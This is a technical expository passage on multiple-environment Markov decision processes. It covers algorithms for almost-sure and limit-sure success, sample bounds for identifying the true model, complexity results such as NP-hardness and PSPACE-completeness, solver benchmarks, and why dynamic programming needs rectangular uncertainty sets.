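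This shrinking allows a recursive algorithm to decide whether a policy can succeed with probability 1 in all k models. For each revealing transition, the algorithm first solves the problem from the next state for the smaller set of models that remain. It then redirects the transition to a permanent "win" state if the answer is yes and to a permanent "lose" state if it is no. In the result, called the *revealed form*, every transition between undecided states is possible in all k models, so the algorithm can solve this part without tracking the set of models. The recursion is at most k levels deep because each level removes at least one model.

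Remembering which models remain possible can take a lot of memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct MEMDPs with 2n models in n pairs. In the first half of the run, each of n random steps rules out one model from a different pair. In the second half, the policy has n guesses and succeeds as soon as it guesses the true model. To succeed with probability 1, it must guess each of the n remaining models, so it must remember which of the 2ⁿ possible sets remains. With 20 models, such a policy needs at least 1,024 memory values, although the number of states grows only in proportion to n.

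### Succeeding with probability 1 in two models

A robot at a junction has to reach a depot. In model 1, every left gate opens with probability 0.5 at each attempt and every right gate is locked for good. In model 2 it is the other way round. The layout is the same in both:

| Place | Available actions |
|---|---|
| Junction | Try a left gate to the depot, or take a one-way ramp to the yard |
| Yard | Try a right gate to the depot, or take a one-way tunnel to the cellar |
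| Cellar | Try a left gate to the depot |

Raskin and Sankur decide such questions for two models in polynomial time. Their algorithm for reaching a target works on the revealed form:

1. Find the states from which the target can be reached with probability 1 in each model separately, and discard all others.
2. Remove every action that might lead to a discarded state in either model.
3. Check whether the remaining actions still suffice to reach the target with probability 1 from the starting state in each model.

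If they do, the algorithm takes a successful memoryless policy for each model and combines the two. The robot can choose between them at random at every step, or follow each in turn for as many steps as there are states. It never enters a discarded state, and each time it follows the right policy for long enough, it has a positive chance of reaching the target. Because this chance keeps recurring, the robot eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

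In the gate example, step 1 discards the cellar because the robot can't succeed from there in model 2. Step 2 removes the tunnel. Step 3 then finds that the robot can reach the depot from the junction in both models, through the left gate in model 1 and via the ramp and the right gate in model 2. As printed, the algorithm would stop here and return yes. But without the tunnel, the yard is a trap in model 1. A robot that chooses at random between the left gate and the ramp is twice as likely to take the ramp as to get through the gate, so it succeeds in model 1 with probability only 1/3.

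Repeating the steps until nothing changes fixes this. The algorithm in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) does so for any number of models. The second round discards the yard and removes the ramp. In the third round, the robot can't reach the depot from the junction in model 2, so the answer is no. If the yard also had a left gate, the second round would keep the yard, and the robot could take the ramp and then alternate between the two gates.

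Tasks such as G F depot need a rule for when to stop alternating. Chatterjee and colleagues' policy follows one model's solution for a limited number of steps. If the run has then entered an end component in which that solution would stay forever and satisfy the task, the policy keeps following it. Otherwise it switches to the next model's solution. If the policy settles on the wrong model, the run either stays in the component and satisfies the task anyway, or leaves by a revealing transition to a state from which the policy can still succeed with fewer models.

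The algorithm takes time proportional to at most |S|⁴ · |A| · k · 2ᵏ for |S| product states, |A| actions and k models. The factor 2ᵏ is the number of sets of models that may remain. Whether a policy succeeds with probability 1 depends only on the supports, so when several models have the same supports, the user can keep one and drop the rest before starting.

### The missing card and the duplicate card

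The robot at the junction has no policy that succeeds with probability 1, but it has policies that come arbitrarily close. If it tries the left gate seven times and then takes the ramp, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.992 in model 1 and with probability 1 in model 2. More attempts at the gate raise the probability in model 1. Success is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure. Limit-sure and almost-sure success always coincide in a single known MDP and in a rectangular robust MDP.

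Chatterjee and colleagues explain the distinction with two card games. In the first, someone removes one card from a deck of 52. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and wins by naming the missing card. Each card that appears rules out the model in which it is missing. Once all 51 remaining cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, only one model is left and the player knows the missing card. It is possible that some card never appears, but this has probability 0, so the player wins almost surely.

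In the second game, someone adds a duplicate of one card and the player has to name it. Every card can now appear in every model, so no draw rules out a model. The player can count how often each card is drawn and name the most frequent one, and more draws make a mistake less likely. But the wrong card may still be ahead after any finite number of draws, and a player who never guesses loses, so success is only limit-sure, meaning that its probability can be made arbitrarily close to 1 but not equal to 1.

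### Sampling inside shared end components

In a general MEMDP, a policy can collect evidence safely in the *shared end components*, which are sets of product states and actions that form an end component in every model. The policy can stay in such a component indefinitely and return to any of its states with probability 1, whichever model is in force. If some transition row in the component differs between the models, the policy can estimate that row, decide which model is in force and then follow that model's optimal policy.

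Raskin and Sankur work out how many samples are enough. Let action a in state s lead to s′ with probability d₁ in model 1 and a larger probability d₂ in model 2. The policy takes a in s a total of K times and counts how often s′ follows. If the observed frequency is below the midpoint of d₁ and d₂, it chooses model 1, and otherwise model 2. A mistake requires the frequency to be off by at least (d₂ − d₁)/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

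$$e^{-2K\left(\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}\right)^2}=e^{-K(d_2-d_1)^2/2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to ε and solving for K gives

$$K=\frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{(d_2-d_1)^2}.$$

For a difference of 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is 2 × 4.605/0.04 ≈ 230.3, so 231 samples suffice. The difference between the models matters far more than the required confidence. Reducing ε to 0.0001 doubles the bound, so 461 samples suffice, while reducing the difference to 0.02 multiplies the bound by 100. The bound is also conservative, since a normal approximation suggests that about 130 samples are enough for probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

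After sampling, the policy succeeds in each model with probability at least (1 − ε) times that model's optimum. From a shared end component that distinguishes two models, the fixed-model value therefore equals the smaller of the two single-model optima, which is the upper bound in the four-number test. Not knowing the model makes the task take longer but does not lower this value. If the robot needs 50 steps on average to return to the informative state, 231 samples take about 11,500 steps.

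With more than two models, Chatterjee and colleagues compare the observed frequency with the probability in one reference model. If the two are close, the policy keeps the models with this probability, and otherwise it keeps the rest. The frequency can now be wrong in either direction, so for the paper's number of samples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error probability by 2ε rather than ε. Replacing ln(1/ε) with ln(2/ε) corrects this and raises the number of samples from 231 to 265. In the duplicate-card game, the duplicate appears with probability 2/53 and every other card with probability 1/53. By the same inequality, classifying all 52 cards correctly with probability 0.99 takes about 48,000 draws.

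The end component has to lie in the product, not just in the original system. If the task sets a deadline, each attempt changes the automaton state, so the run never returns to the same product state. A policy can still learn from its few attempts, but it can't postpone its decision until it has enough data to identify the model.

### Deciding whether success is limit-sure

For two models, Raskin and Sankur reduce the limit-sure question to the almost-sure one. They first replace each shared end component whose transition probabilities differ between the models with a single choice that succeeds in each model with that model's optimal probability. They merge the states of each remaining shared end component, where the models are identical, and keep the actions that lead out.

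The remaining end components, such as the junction, are end components of only one model. In model 2, a robot that keeps trying the left gate stays at the junction forever, while in model 1 it eventually reaches the depot. Raskin and Sankur call a component *good* if taking all of its actions at random succeeds with probability 1 in the other model. The policy can stay in a good component long enough that it will very probably succeed if the other model is in force. If it has not succeeded by then, it switches to the optimal policy for the component's own model. If p is the smallest positive transition probability, ln ε/ln(1 − p) opportunities to leave are enough. For p = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this gives the seven attempts at the gate.

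The algorithm therefore marks a good component as a target if the policy can succeed from there with probability 1 in the component's own model. The junction qualifies as a target because the ramp and the right gate lead to the depot with probability 1 in model 2. The algorithm then runs the almost-sure algorithm on the modified MEMDP.

Chatterjee and colleagues extend this to any number of models. Let the policy take, at random, all actions that keep it in the states where success is still limit-sure. The run ends up in some end component of the true model, and there are three possibilities:

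- The set is not an end component in some other model. If the run stays there for a long time, the policy can discard that model with a small risk of error.
- The set is an end component in all models, and some row differs between them. The policy can sample that row and discard the models that do not fit.
- The set is an end component in all models, and the models are identical there. There is nothing left to learn, so the policy must be able to satisfy the task with probability 1 from this set.

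The first two cases lead to a problem with fewer models, which the algorithm solves recursively. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that deterministic policies with enough memory are sufficient for both almost-sure and limit-sure success.

### When the value is below 1

Randomization can raise the guarantee when the best possible guarantee is below 1. One example is a variant of a card game from Bordais and Raskin. In model 1, the deck has three cards of type 1 and two of type 2. In model 2, it has one card of type 1 and three of type 2. The player sees one random card and then guesses which type is more common.

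Guessing the type of the card succeeds with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.75 in model 2, so it guarantees 0.6. No deterministic policy guarantees more. But a player who sees a card of type 2 can still guess type 1 with probability 3/23. This raises the success probability in model 1 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/23 ≈ 0.652 and lowers it in model 2 to 0.75 × 20/23 ≈ 0.652. The guarantee is now 15/23, which is the best possible. (Bordais and Raskin give 2/3 for this variant, but the deck compositions they state yield 15/23.)

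An optimal policy may also need infinite memory. In an example of Raskin and Sankur's, a state offers a test that the policy must repeat until the run moves on to a final choice. Let the test have these outcomes:

| Outcome of the test | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct return | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Return by a detour | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Move on to the final choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At the final choice, one action succeeds only in model 1 and the other only in model 2. The policy can't control when testing stops, so it has to use whatever evidence it has by then. The best rule is to compare the number of direct returns with the number of detours and choose the action that succeeds in the model they favour, or toss a fair coin if the numbers are equal. This guarantees a success probability of 0.658. A policy that remembers only the last return guarantees 0.6, and one that remembers nothing guarantees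 0.5.

The difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so no finite memory can record it exactly. If a long series of direct returns is followed by a long enough run of detours, a finite-memory policy must return to an earlier memory value, and its memory then repeats in a cycle. The policy therefore makes the same final choice after a few detours as after very many. One of these choices goes against the evidence, and correcting it would improve the policy. However, Raskin and Sankur prove that finite-memory policies can come arbitrarily close to the value.

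We can compute a policy directly by fixing the number of memory values and treating the policy's action and memory-update probabilities as unknowns. The value equations are then quadratic, because they multiply these probabilities by the unknown values of the next states, and a solver can handle them in polynomial space. The result is the best policy of that size, and its value is a lower bound on the fixed-model value.

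Bordais and Raskin take a different route, through the average over the models. A policy that starts with a probability b(i) for each model can update it by Bayes' rule after every transition:

$$b'(i)=\frac{b(i)\,P_i(s,a,s')}{\sum_j b(j)\,P_j(s,a,s')}.$$

Suppose one type of card makes up two thirds of the deck, and the player initially gives probability 3/4 to the model in which this is type 2. A card of type 2 raises the probability to 6/7, and a card of type 1 lowers it to 3/5. For a given initial distribution and precision γ, their algorithm approximates the best average success probability recursively:

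1. If only one model has positive probability, solve that MDP in the ordinary way.
2. If some model's probability has fallen to γ/(3k) or less, or the run has made a certain number of informative observations, drop the least likely model and start again with the rest.
3. Otherwise, compute the updated distribution for every informative transition and solve the problem from there. Replace each such transition with a move to "win" that has the resulting probability, and solve the MDP that this produces.

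Dropping a model changes the value by at most that model's probability. Limiting the number of observations is safe because, after enough of them, at least one model very likely has a tiny probability.

The fixed-model value is the lowest of these averages over all initial distributions. Running the algorithm on a fine grid of distributions can therefore approximate this value. For two models, a search similar to bisection needs only about log(1/ε) runs.

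The worst initial distribution gives the value but not necessarily a good policy. In the card game with unequal decks, the worst distribution gives model 1 probability 15/23. The two guesses are then equally good after a card of type 2, so always guessing type 1 is optimal on average. But this policy never succeeds in model 2. Achieving the worst-case guarantee requires mixing the tied guesses in the right proportions, which optimizing the average does not determine.

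### Upper bounds and partially observable MDPs

In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the policy sees only an observation that several states may share. One can turn a MEMDP into a POMDP by making the model's index a hidden part of the state. The POMDP then has k copies of every state, and the policy observes which state it is in but not which copy.

General POMDPs are much harder to solve, because their hidden part can keep changing and uncertainty that the policy has resolved can return. The table compares the known upper bounds, measured in the size of the product:

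| Question | MEMDP, fixed number of models | MEMDP, any number of models | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach a target almost surely? | Polynomial time | Polynomial space | Exponential time |
| Can it satisfy a parity or Rabin condition almost surely? | Polynomial time | Polynomial space | Undecidable |
| Can it satisfy a parity condition limit-surely? | Polynomial time | Polynomial space | Undecidable |
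| What is the value, up to an error ε? | Exponential space | Exponential space | Undecidable |

A polynomial-space (PSPACE) algorithm uses a polynomial amount of memory but may still take exponential time. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove the PSPACE bound for reaching a target. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) extends it to Rabin conditions and hence to all LTL tasks. For a single MDP, an algorithm can examine the Rabin pairs one at a time. The paper shows that this does not work for MEMDPs in general, but does work once the set of remaining models can no longer change.

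To approximate the value, Raskin and Sankur's procedure for two models and Chatterjee and colleagues' procedure for any number of models both need double exponential space. The most recent improvement, by Bordais and Raskin, reduces this to exponential space, or to polynomial space if the input probabilities are written in unary, where 1/1000 takes about 1,000 symbols instead of about ten. Deciding whether the value reaches an exact threshold is NP-hard even for two models.

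Raskin and Sankur say that MEMDPs are a special case of POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues disagree, because deterministic policies are always sufficient in a POMDP but not in a MEMDP. The disagreement comes from how the model is chosen. A POMDP needs an initial distribution over its hidden states, so it can represent a MEMDP in which each model has a known probability. As Bordais and Raskin point out, it cannot represent one in which an adversary picks the model after seeing the policy.

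When the goal is to succeed with probability 1, it makes no difference whether a policy is judged by its average or its worst case over the models. If every model has a positive initial probability, the average success probability is 1 only if the policy succeeds with probability 1 in every model. A user can therefore give the models equal probabilities and pass the problem to a POMDP solver. For success probabilities below 1, the solver would maximize the average instead of the worst case.

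### Solvers and measured running times

Van der Vegt and colleagues implemented PaGE, a solver for reaching a target with probability 1, on top of Storm. It explores pairs of a system state and a set of remaining models. Building every pair would take too much computation, so PaGE builds only some of them and analyses these twice, counting the unexplored pairs at the edge once as wins and once as losses. Pairs with the same result in both analyses are settled. A policy that succeeds for a set of models also succeeds for every subset, so one result can settle many pairs that PaGE has not explored.

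PaGE simplifies the problem by solving a game in which an opponent picks one of the remaining models at every step. This brings back some of the pessimism of letting nature switch models. If the robot in the yard had a gate of each kind, the opponent could apply model 2 whenever the robot tried the left gate and model 1 whenever it tried the right one, and neither gate would ever open. Alternating between the gates succeeds in both fixed models but loses this game. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the game gives the correct answer if the MEMDP's only cycles are states that the run never leaves. With other cycles, PaGE may miss a policy that exists.

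The experiments compared PaGE with two POMDP methods available in Storm, with limits of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. On one family of problems that have no successful policy, the results were:

| Models | States | Actions per state | PaGE, better search order | PaGE, other search order | POMDP belief method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 21 | 0.8 s | 173.8 s | 576.1 s |
| 24 | 50 | 25 | 8.3 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
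| 32 | 66 | 33 | 347.7 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The original systems are tiny, but the number of explored pairs rose from 9,005 with 20 models to 337,177 with 32, and the running time rose by a factor of more than 400. The order of exploration mattered as much as the choice of method. The second POMDP method, which encodes the search for a policy as a logical satisfiability problem, can find policies but can't show that none exists. PaGE was faster than the belief method on almost all the benchmarks, except for some where the belief method could build its state space more quickly.

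Solvers for other objectives use different techniques. Bovy and colleagues note that earlier work on MEMDPs used integer programming to maximize the worst-case reward, and they develop a form of value iteration for multi-environment POMDPs. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) reports an algorithm that outperforms the previous leading tool on tasks with a fixed number of steps in these models. An ordinary MEMDP is the special case in which the policy sees the whole state, so such algorithms can also be applied to LTL tasks with a deadline.

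## Why the exact problem is hard when the models are kept together

Robust value iteration stores one number for each product state, the highest probability of satisfying the LTL formula that a policy can guarantee from there. These numbers are enough to compute the values of earlier states when the uncertainty set is rectangular, but not when the models are linked. An exact method for linked models has to store more information, and the amount can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

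### One number per state is not enough

Suppose the policy in the two-door example has tried door a and failed. The system is now in the product state (outside, one left), and the policy has three natural choices for its last attempt:

| Last attempt | Success from here, model 1 | Success from here, model 2 | Success from the start, model 1 | Success from the start, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
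| Door a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Door b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Either at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

From this state alone, the random choice is best because it guarantees 0.5, while any single door guarantees only 0.1. A recursion that stores 0.5 here and repeats the calculation one step earlier gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. That is the value of a different game, in which nature may replace the whole model between attempts.

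The policy that achieves the fixed-model value of 0.91 tries door a first and, if that fails, door b. Model 1 is the worst case for b, but in model 1 the first attempt at a usually succeeds, so the policy seldom needs a second attempt. If the policy had started with b and failed, it would have reached the same product state, but the right choice there would have been a. The model that matters at (outside, one left) therefore depends on how the run got there, so the worst next value is not a function of the product state.

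An exact recursion has to keep the success probabilities for all models side by side. Let A(s) be the set of vectors (v(1), …, v(k)) such that some policy starting in product state s succeeds with probability v(i) in model i. For a task that ends after a limited number of steps, one can compute these sets backwards:

$$A(s)=\operatorname{conv}\bigcup_a\Big\{\Big(\sum_{s'}P_i(s,a,s')\,v_{s'}(i)\Big)_{i=1}^{k}\ :\ v_{s'}\in A(s')\Big\}.$$

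The policy picks an action and then, for each possible next state, any vector available there. Taking the convex hull of the resulting vectors accounts for randomization. In the door example, A(one left) is the line segment from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and A(two left) is the triangle with corners (0.99, 0.19), (0.91, 0.91) and (0.19, 0.99). The fixed-model value is 0.91, the largest value that the smaller coordinate reaches in the triangle.

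This recursion is correct, but the number of corners can double at every step.

### NP-hardness for two models without cycles

Raskin and Sankur prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single policy can reach a target with given probabilities in two models, even if the models have no cycles except at final states. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

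The hardness proof starts from the *Product-Partition* problem, which asks whether a list of positive integers v₁, …, vₙ can be split into two groups with equal products. The list 2, 3, 6 can be split this way because 2 × 3 = 6. The list 2, 2, 9 also has a total product of 36, but it cannot be split because each group would need a product of 6, and no selection from the list gives 6.

The reduction turns the list into a longer version of the door example. A visitor climbs past n landings, each with a door a and a door b, and may try one door per landing:

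| Door tried at landing i | Model 1: inside | Model 1: next landing | Model 2: inside | Model 2: next landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 − 1/vᵢ | 1/vᵢ | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1/vᵢ | 1/vᵢ |

After a failure at the last landing, the visitor is locked out for good. The task is F inside.

A deterministic policy is a list of doors, one for each landing. The policy chooses again only if every attempt so far has failed, so it never receives two different observations that it could respond to differently. The hardness therefore doesn't come from having to learn which model is in force.

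Let V be the product of all the numbers vᵢ, and let W = 1/V. A given list of doors fails in model 1 with probability x, the product of 1/vᵢ over the landings where the policy tries door a. It fails in model 2 with probability W/x, the product of 1/vᵢ over the other landings. The question is whether some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − √W in both models.

If the numbers can be split evenly, the policy tries a at the landings of one group and b at the others. Both failure probabilities are then √W, so the answer is yes.

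For the converse, a randomized policy amounts to a random choice among lists of doors. To meet both thresholds, the average of x and the average of W/x must each be at most √W, so the average of their sum must be at most 2√W. But for every list of doors,

$$x+\frac{W}{x}=2\sqrt W+\left(\sqrt x-\sqrt{\frac{W}{x}}\right)^2.$$

The square is never negative, so it must be zero for every list that the policy uses with positive probability. For each such list, x = √W, and the landings where that list uses action a form a group with product √V, so an even split exists. Raskin and Sankur reach the same conclusion by a longer estimate. The reduction takes polynomial time. If V is not a perfect square, the answer to the partition problem is immediately no.

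The two short lists show both outcomes. Exchanging the doors at every landing exchanges the two failure probabilities, so the table gives only one policy of each such pair:

| Numbers | Door a tried at | Failure in model 1 | Failure in model 2 | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6 | the 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 12/72 |
| 2, 3, 6 | the 3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 15/72 |
| 2, 3, 6 | the 2 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 20/72 |
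| 2, 3, 6 | no landing | 1 | 1/36 | 37/72 |
| 2, 2, 9 | the 9 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 13/72 |
| 2, 2, 9 | one of the 2s | 1/2 | 1/18 | 20/72 |
| 2, 2, 9 | no landing | 1 | 1/36 | 37/72 |

With 2, 3, 6, the first policy succeeds with probability 5/6 in both models, which is exactly the threshold. With 2, 2, 9, a policy can toss a coin to choose between trying a only at the 9 and trying b only at the 9. It then fails with probability 13/72 in each model, so it succeeds with probability 59/72, which is 1/72 short of the threshold. No policy does better, because the average failure probability over the two models can't be lower than the smallest average in the table.

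Raskin and Sankur first name the end of the chain as the target, with threshold √W, but in the last step of the proof they switch to the other final state, with threshold 1 − √W. This section uses the second version because the first would not work. A policy can toss one coin at the start to choose a door and then try that door at every landing. It reaches the end of the chain with probability (1 + W)/2 in each model, which is never less than √W, so under the first version the answer would be yes for every list of numbers.

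The direction matters so much because the failure pairs (x, W/x) from the exact recursion all lie on a hyperbola that bends towards the origin. None of them is an average of the others, so each is a corner of the set. If the vᵢ are different primes, there are 2ⁿ corners, more than a billion for 30 landings. Finding a policy with low failure probabilities requires a search among the corners on the curved side, while finding one with high failure probabilities requires only the two ends of the curve and the straight line between them.

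The problem remains NP-hard when the search is restricted to memoryless policies, because the visitor sees each landing only once and the successful policy in a "yes" instance is already memoryless. It also remains NP-hard when all rows for a state-action pair have the same support. One can halve every probability of moving on and send the rest inside, so that even the wrong door opens half the time. This multiplies every failure probability by 2⁻ⁿ, and the same argument works with the threshold 1 − 2⁻ⁿ√W.

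The rectangular value of the original chain is easy to compute but useless, because it is 0 for both lists. Nature uses model 2's row whenever the policy tries a and model 1's row whenever it tries b, so no door ever opens.

### Approximate answers

The *gap problem* allows a small error ε. An algorithm must answer yes if some policy meets all thresholds and no if every policy misses at least one of them by more than ε. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable. Raskin and Sankur state that this problem is also NP-hard, using the same chain with any ε below √W/4.

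That range is too wide. For the numbers 2, 2, 9, it allows errors up to 1/24, or 3/72, but the best policy misses the threshold by only 1/72. With ε = 2/72, for example, either answer is acceptable, so the algorithm's answer doesn't show whether a partition exists.

A smaller ε repairs the proof. Let m and m′ be the products of the two groups, so that mm′ = V. The average failure probability is (1/m + 1/m′)/2 = (m + m′)/(2V). If V is a perfect square and no even split exists, m + m′ is an integer greater than 2√V and hence at least 2√V + 1. The average failure is then at least

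$$\frac{2\sqrt V+1}{2V}=\sqrt W+\frac W2,$$

so every policy misses a threshold by at least W/2, and any ε below W/2 works. The list 2, 2, 9 attains this bound exactly.

The gap problem is therefore NP-hard when ε is part of the input and may shrink as the model grows. This result is much weaker than NP-hardness for a fixed error such as 0.01. With 20 landings and numbers of at least 2, W/2 is below 0.0000005. Few users know their transition probabilities well enough for a difference of that size to matter.

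For two models without cycles, rounding gives an efficient approximation. The method computes the sets A(s) backwards and, after each step, rounds the coordinates of their corners down to multiples of ε/d, where d is the largest possible number of steps. Each step loses at most ε/d, so the total error is at most ε. Among corners with the same first coordinate, only the one with the largest second coordinate matters, so at most d/ε + 1 corners remain per state. For 20 steps and an error of 0.01, this is at most 2,001 corners. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. But the grid has one dimension per model, so the number of corners and the running time can grow quickly as models are added.

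### Long lists of models

Chatterjee and colleagues report that even deciding whether a policy can succeed almost surely (with probability 1) in all models is PSPACE-complete when the number of models is part of the input. This holds even for reach tasks, and the same is true of limit-sure success. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, so they are at least as hard as every problem in NP.

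A reduction from *quantified Boolean formulas* shows where the difficulty comes from. Such a formula puts "for every" or "there is" in front of each variable and then lists clauses that all have to hold, for example

$$\forall x\ \exists y:\ (x\lor y)\land(\neg x\lor\neg y).$$

The MEMDP has one model for each clause. The system goes through the variables in order. A fair coin sets each "for every" variable, and the policy sets each "there is" variable by its choice of action. In model j, the run moves to "won" as soon as a variable gets a value that makes clause j true. If no variable does, the run moves to "lost" after the last one.

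In the example, the policy observes the value of x and sets y to the opposite value. Both clauses then hold for either coin outcome, so the policy succeeds with probability 1 in both models. If the policy must choose y before the coin sets x, no fixed choice satisfies both clauses for both values of x. Choosing y at random succeeds with probability 3/4 in each model, and no policy guarantees more.

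A policy can succeed with probability 1 in all models exactly when the formula is true, because its choices must satisfy every clause for every outcome of the coins. Runs in this construction have a limited number of steps, so some policy attains the best guarantee. Almost-sure and limit-sure success are therefore the same, so both questions are hard.

The same policy must satisfy every clause because the clause being checked depends on the true model, which is unknown. This is easy with only two clauses, and both questions have polynomial-time algorithms for any fixed number of models.

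### Independent rows that stay fixed

The problem can also be hard without linked rows, when each row varies independently within its own interval but nature has to keep the same rows for the whole run. This restriction makes no difference for discounted rewards, but it can for an LTL task.

To see that it can also make the problem NP-hard, take a list of m clauses with three different variables each, and ask whether some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies them all. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Build a system without any choice of actions:

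1. The system draws one of the clauses at random and displays it.
2. It then passes through one state for each variable. In the state for variable i, it displays "true" with probability pᵢ and "false" otherwise. Nature may set pᵢ anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other variables.
3. The task succeeds if the displayed values leave the drawn clause unsatisfied.

A static nature must fix its probabilities before the system draws a clause. It can reduce the success probability to 0 only by choosing probabilities that satisfy every clause with certainty, which is possible exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. Deciding whether the guarantee is 0 therefore solves the satisfiability problem. The task has a short LTL formula and an automaton with only a few states per clause, so the difficulty doesn't come from the automaton's size. The problem remains hard when the intervals exclude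 0 and 1. If every pᵢ must lie between 1/(4m) and 1 − 1/(4m), the worst-case success probability is at most 1/(4m) when a satisfying assignment exists and above 0.42/m when none does.

A switching nature sees the clause before it sets the next variables, so it can always satisfy the clause and bring the guarantee down to 0. A two-variable example shows the loss. The four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y each rule out a different assignment, so any displayed pair of values leaves exactly one clause unsatisfied. With fixed probabilities, the task therefore succeeds with probability 1/4 whatever nature chooses, while the rectangular value is 0.

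The product has several copies of the state for variable i, one for each clause the automaton may have stored, and a static nature must use the same pᵢ in all of them. Fixed rows in the system therefore become parameters shared between states of the product. If the modeller builds the copies into the system itself, the task becomes an ordinary reach task, and the same proof shows that even reach tasks are NP-hard when states share parameters.

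The worst value of a shared parameter may also lie in the middle of its range. If a coin has a fixed but unknown probability p of heads, two tosses agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 1/2, so an algorithm that checks only the endpoints of an interval around 1/2 gets the wrong answer.

### General convex sets

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that computing an optimal robust policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the problem remains NP-hard for convex sets, even though convexity makes many optimization problems easier.

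Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating a given policy can be NP-hard. His proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the *Hamiltonian cycle* problem, which is to decide whether a set of one-way roads between N places allows a round trip that visits every place exactly once. He states the result for discounted rewards, but the same proof covers a reach task if one reads the discount factor γ as the probability that the run continues after each step.

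The task is to return to the starting place before the run stops, and the policy has no choices to make. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities out of each place must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities into each place. These conditions are linear, so the set of allowed probabilities is convex, but the second condition links the probabilities out of different places.

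Let τ be the number of moves until the first return. The task succeeds with probability E[γ^τ], the average of γ^τ over all runs, and the argument bounds this from below:

1. Under the second condition, the run spends the same share of its time in every place it can reach. The average of τ is therefore the number of those places, which is at most N.
2. The function γ^τ is convex in τ, so its average is at least γ to the power of the average of τ, which is at least γ^N.
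3. Equality requires every return to take exactly N moves. Any matrix that satisfies both conditions is a mixture of matrices that assign one road to each place. If one of these contained a shorter loop through the start, the run would sometimes return early. So equality is possible only if a round trip through all N places exists.

For five places and γ = 0.9, the worst-case probability is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 if such a round trip exists and higher otherwise. An algorithm that computed the worst case exactly would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

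The second column of the four-number test may therefore take a lot of computation for a convex set with linked rows. For a list of models, it takes little computation, and only the search for the best policy is hard.

Rectangular sets are easier, though not trivial. Pérez studies discounted rewards with row sets given by linear inequalities, and asks whether some policy guarantees a given reward. For state-action rectangular sets this question is in NP, because one can guess a deterministic policy and evaluate it in polynomial time. For state rectangular sets, the best upper bound in the paper is PSPACE. Optimal policies may have to randomize there, sometimes with irrational probabilities, so one can't simply guess a policy and write its probabilities as fractions. In Grand-Clément's example, which has two states, two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 1/2, the only optimal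 memoryless policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732.

### In what sense dynamic programming needs rectangularity

Dynamic programming works for rectangular sets and fails in the examples above. According to Grand-Clément, no condition weaker than rectangularity is enough for convex sets if the method has to work for every choice of rewards.

Robust value iteration finds the worst row or table of rows in each state separately. The result describes a real model only if a single member of the uncertainty set is worst in all states at once. Grand-Clément calls this the *simultaneous solvability property* and requires it to hold for every assignment of values to the transitions. A compact convex set has the property exactly when it is state rectangular.

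One direction is immediate, because nature can combine the worst choices freely in a rectangular set. For the other, let 𝒫 be compact and convex but not state rectangular, and let ℛ be the smallest state rectangular set that contains it. Some transition function Q then lies in ℛ but not in 𝒫. Because 𝒫 is convex, a hyperplane separates it from Q, so some assignment of values to transitions gives Q a lower total than any member of 𝒫. The separate minima over the states add up to at most Q's total, so no member of 𝒫 can attain them all at once.

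For dynamic programming to work, only the convex hull of the uncertainty set has to be rectangular. Suppose a system has two states and one action, with p and q the probabilities of moving to the first state from each. If (p, q) may be any of the four corners of the unit square, the set is rectangular. Adding the centre (1/2, 1/2) makes the set non-rectangular, because it then contains (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0) but not (0, 1/2). Dynamic programming still works, because some corner is always at least as bad as the centre.

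A second result concerns the policies. Dynamic programming produces a policy that is optimal from every starting state and from every random mixture of starting states. Such a *uniformly optimal* policy need not exist when rows in different states are linked. A variant of one of Grand-Clément's examples has two starting places and an unknown number p between 0 and 1:

| Starting place | Action | Success probability |
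|---|---|---|
| Hall | The only one | 1 − p |
| Yard | Play safe | 1/2 |
| Yard | Gamble | p |

Playing safe from the yard guarantees a success probability of 1/2, while gambling guarantees nothing. Now suppose the run is equally likely to start in the yard or the hall. If the policy plays safe in the yard, the worst case is p = 1, and the overall success probability is only 1/4. If it gambles, the overall probability is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p, because changing p lowers the success probability from one start by as much as it raises it from the other. The best action in the yard therefore depends on whether the run could have started in the hall.

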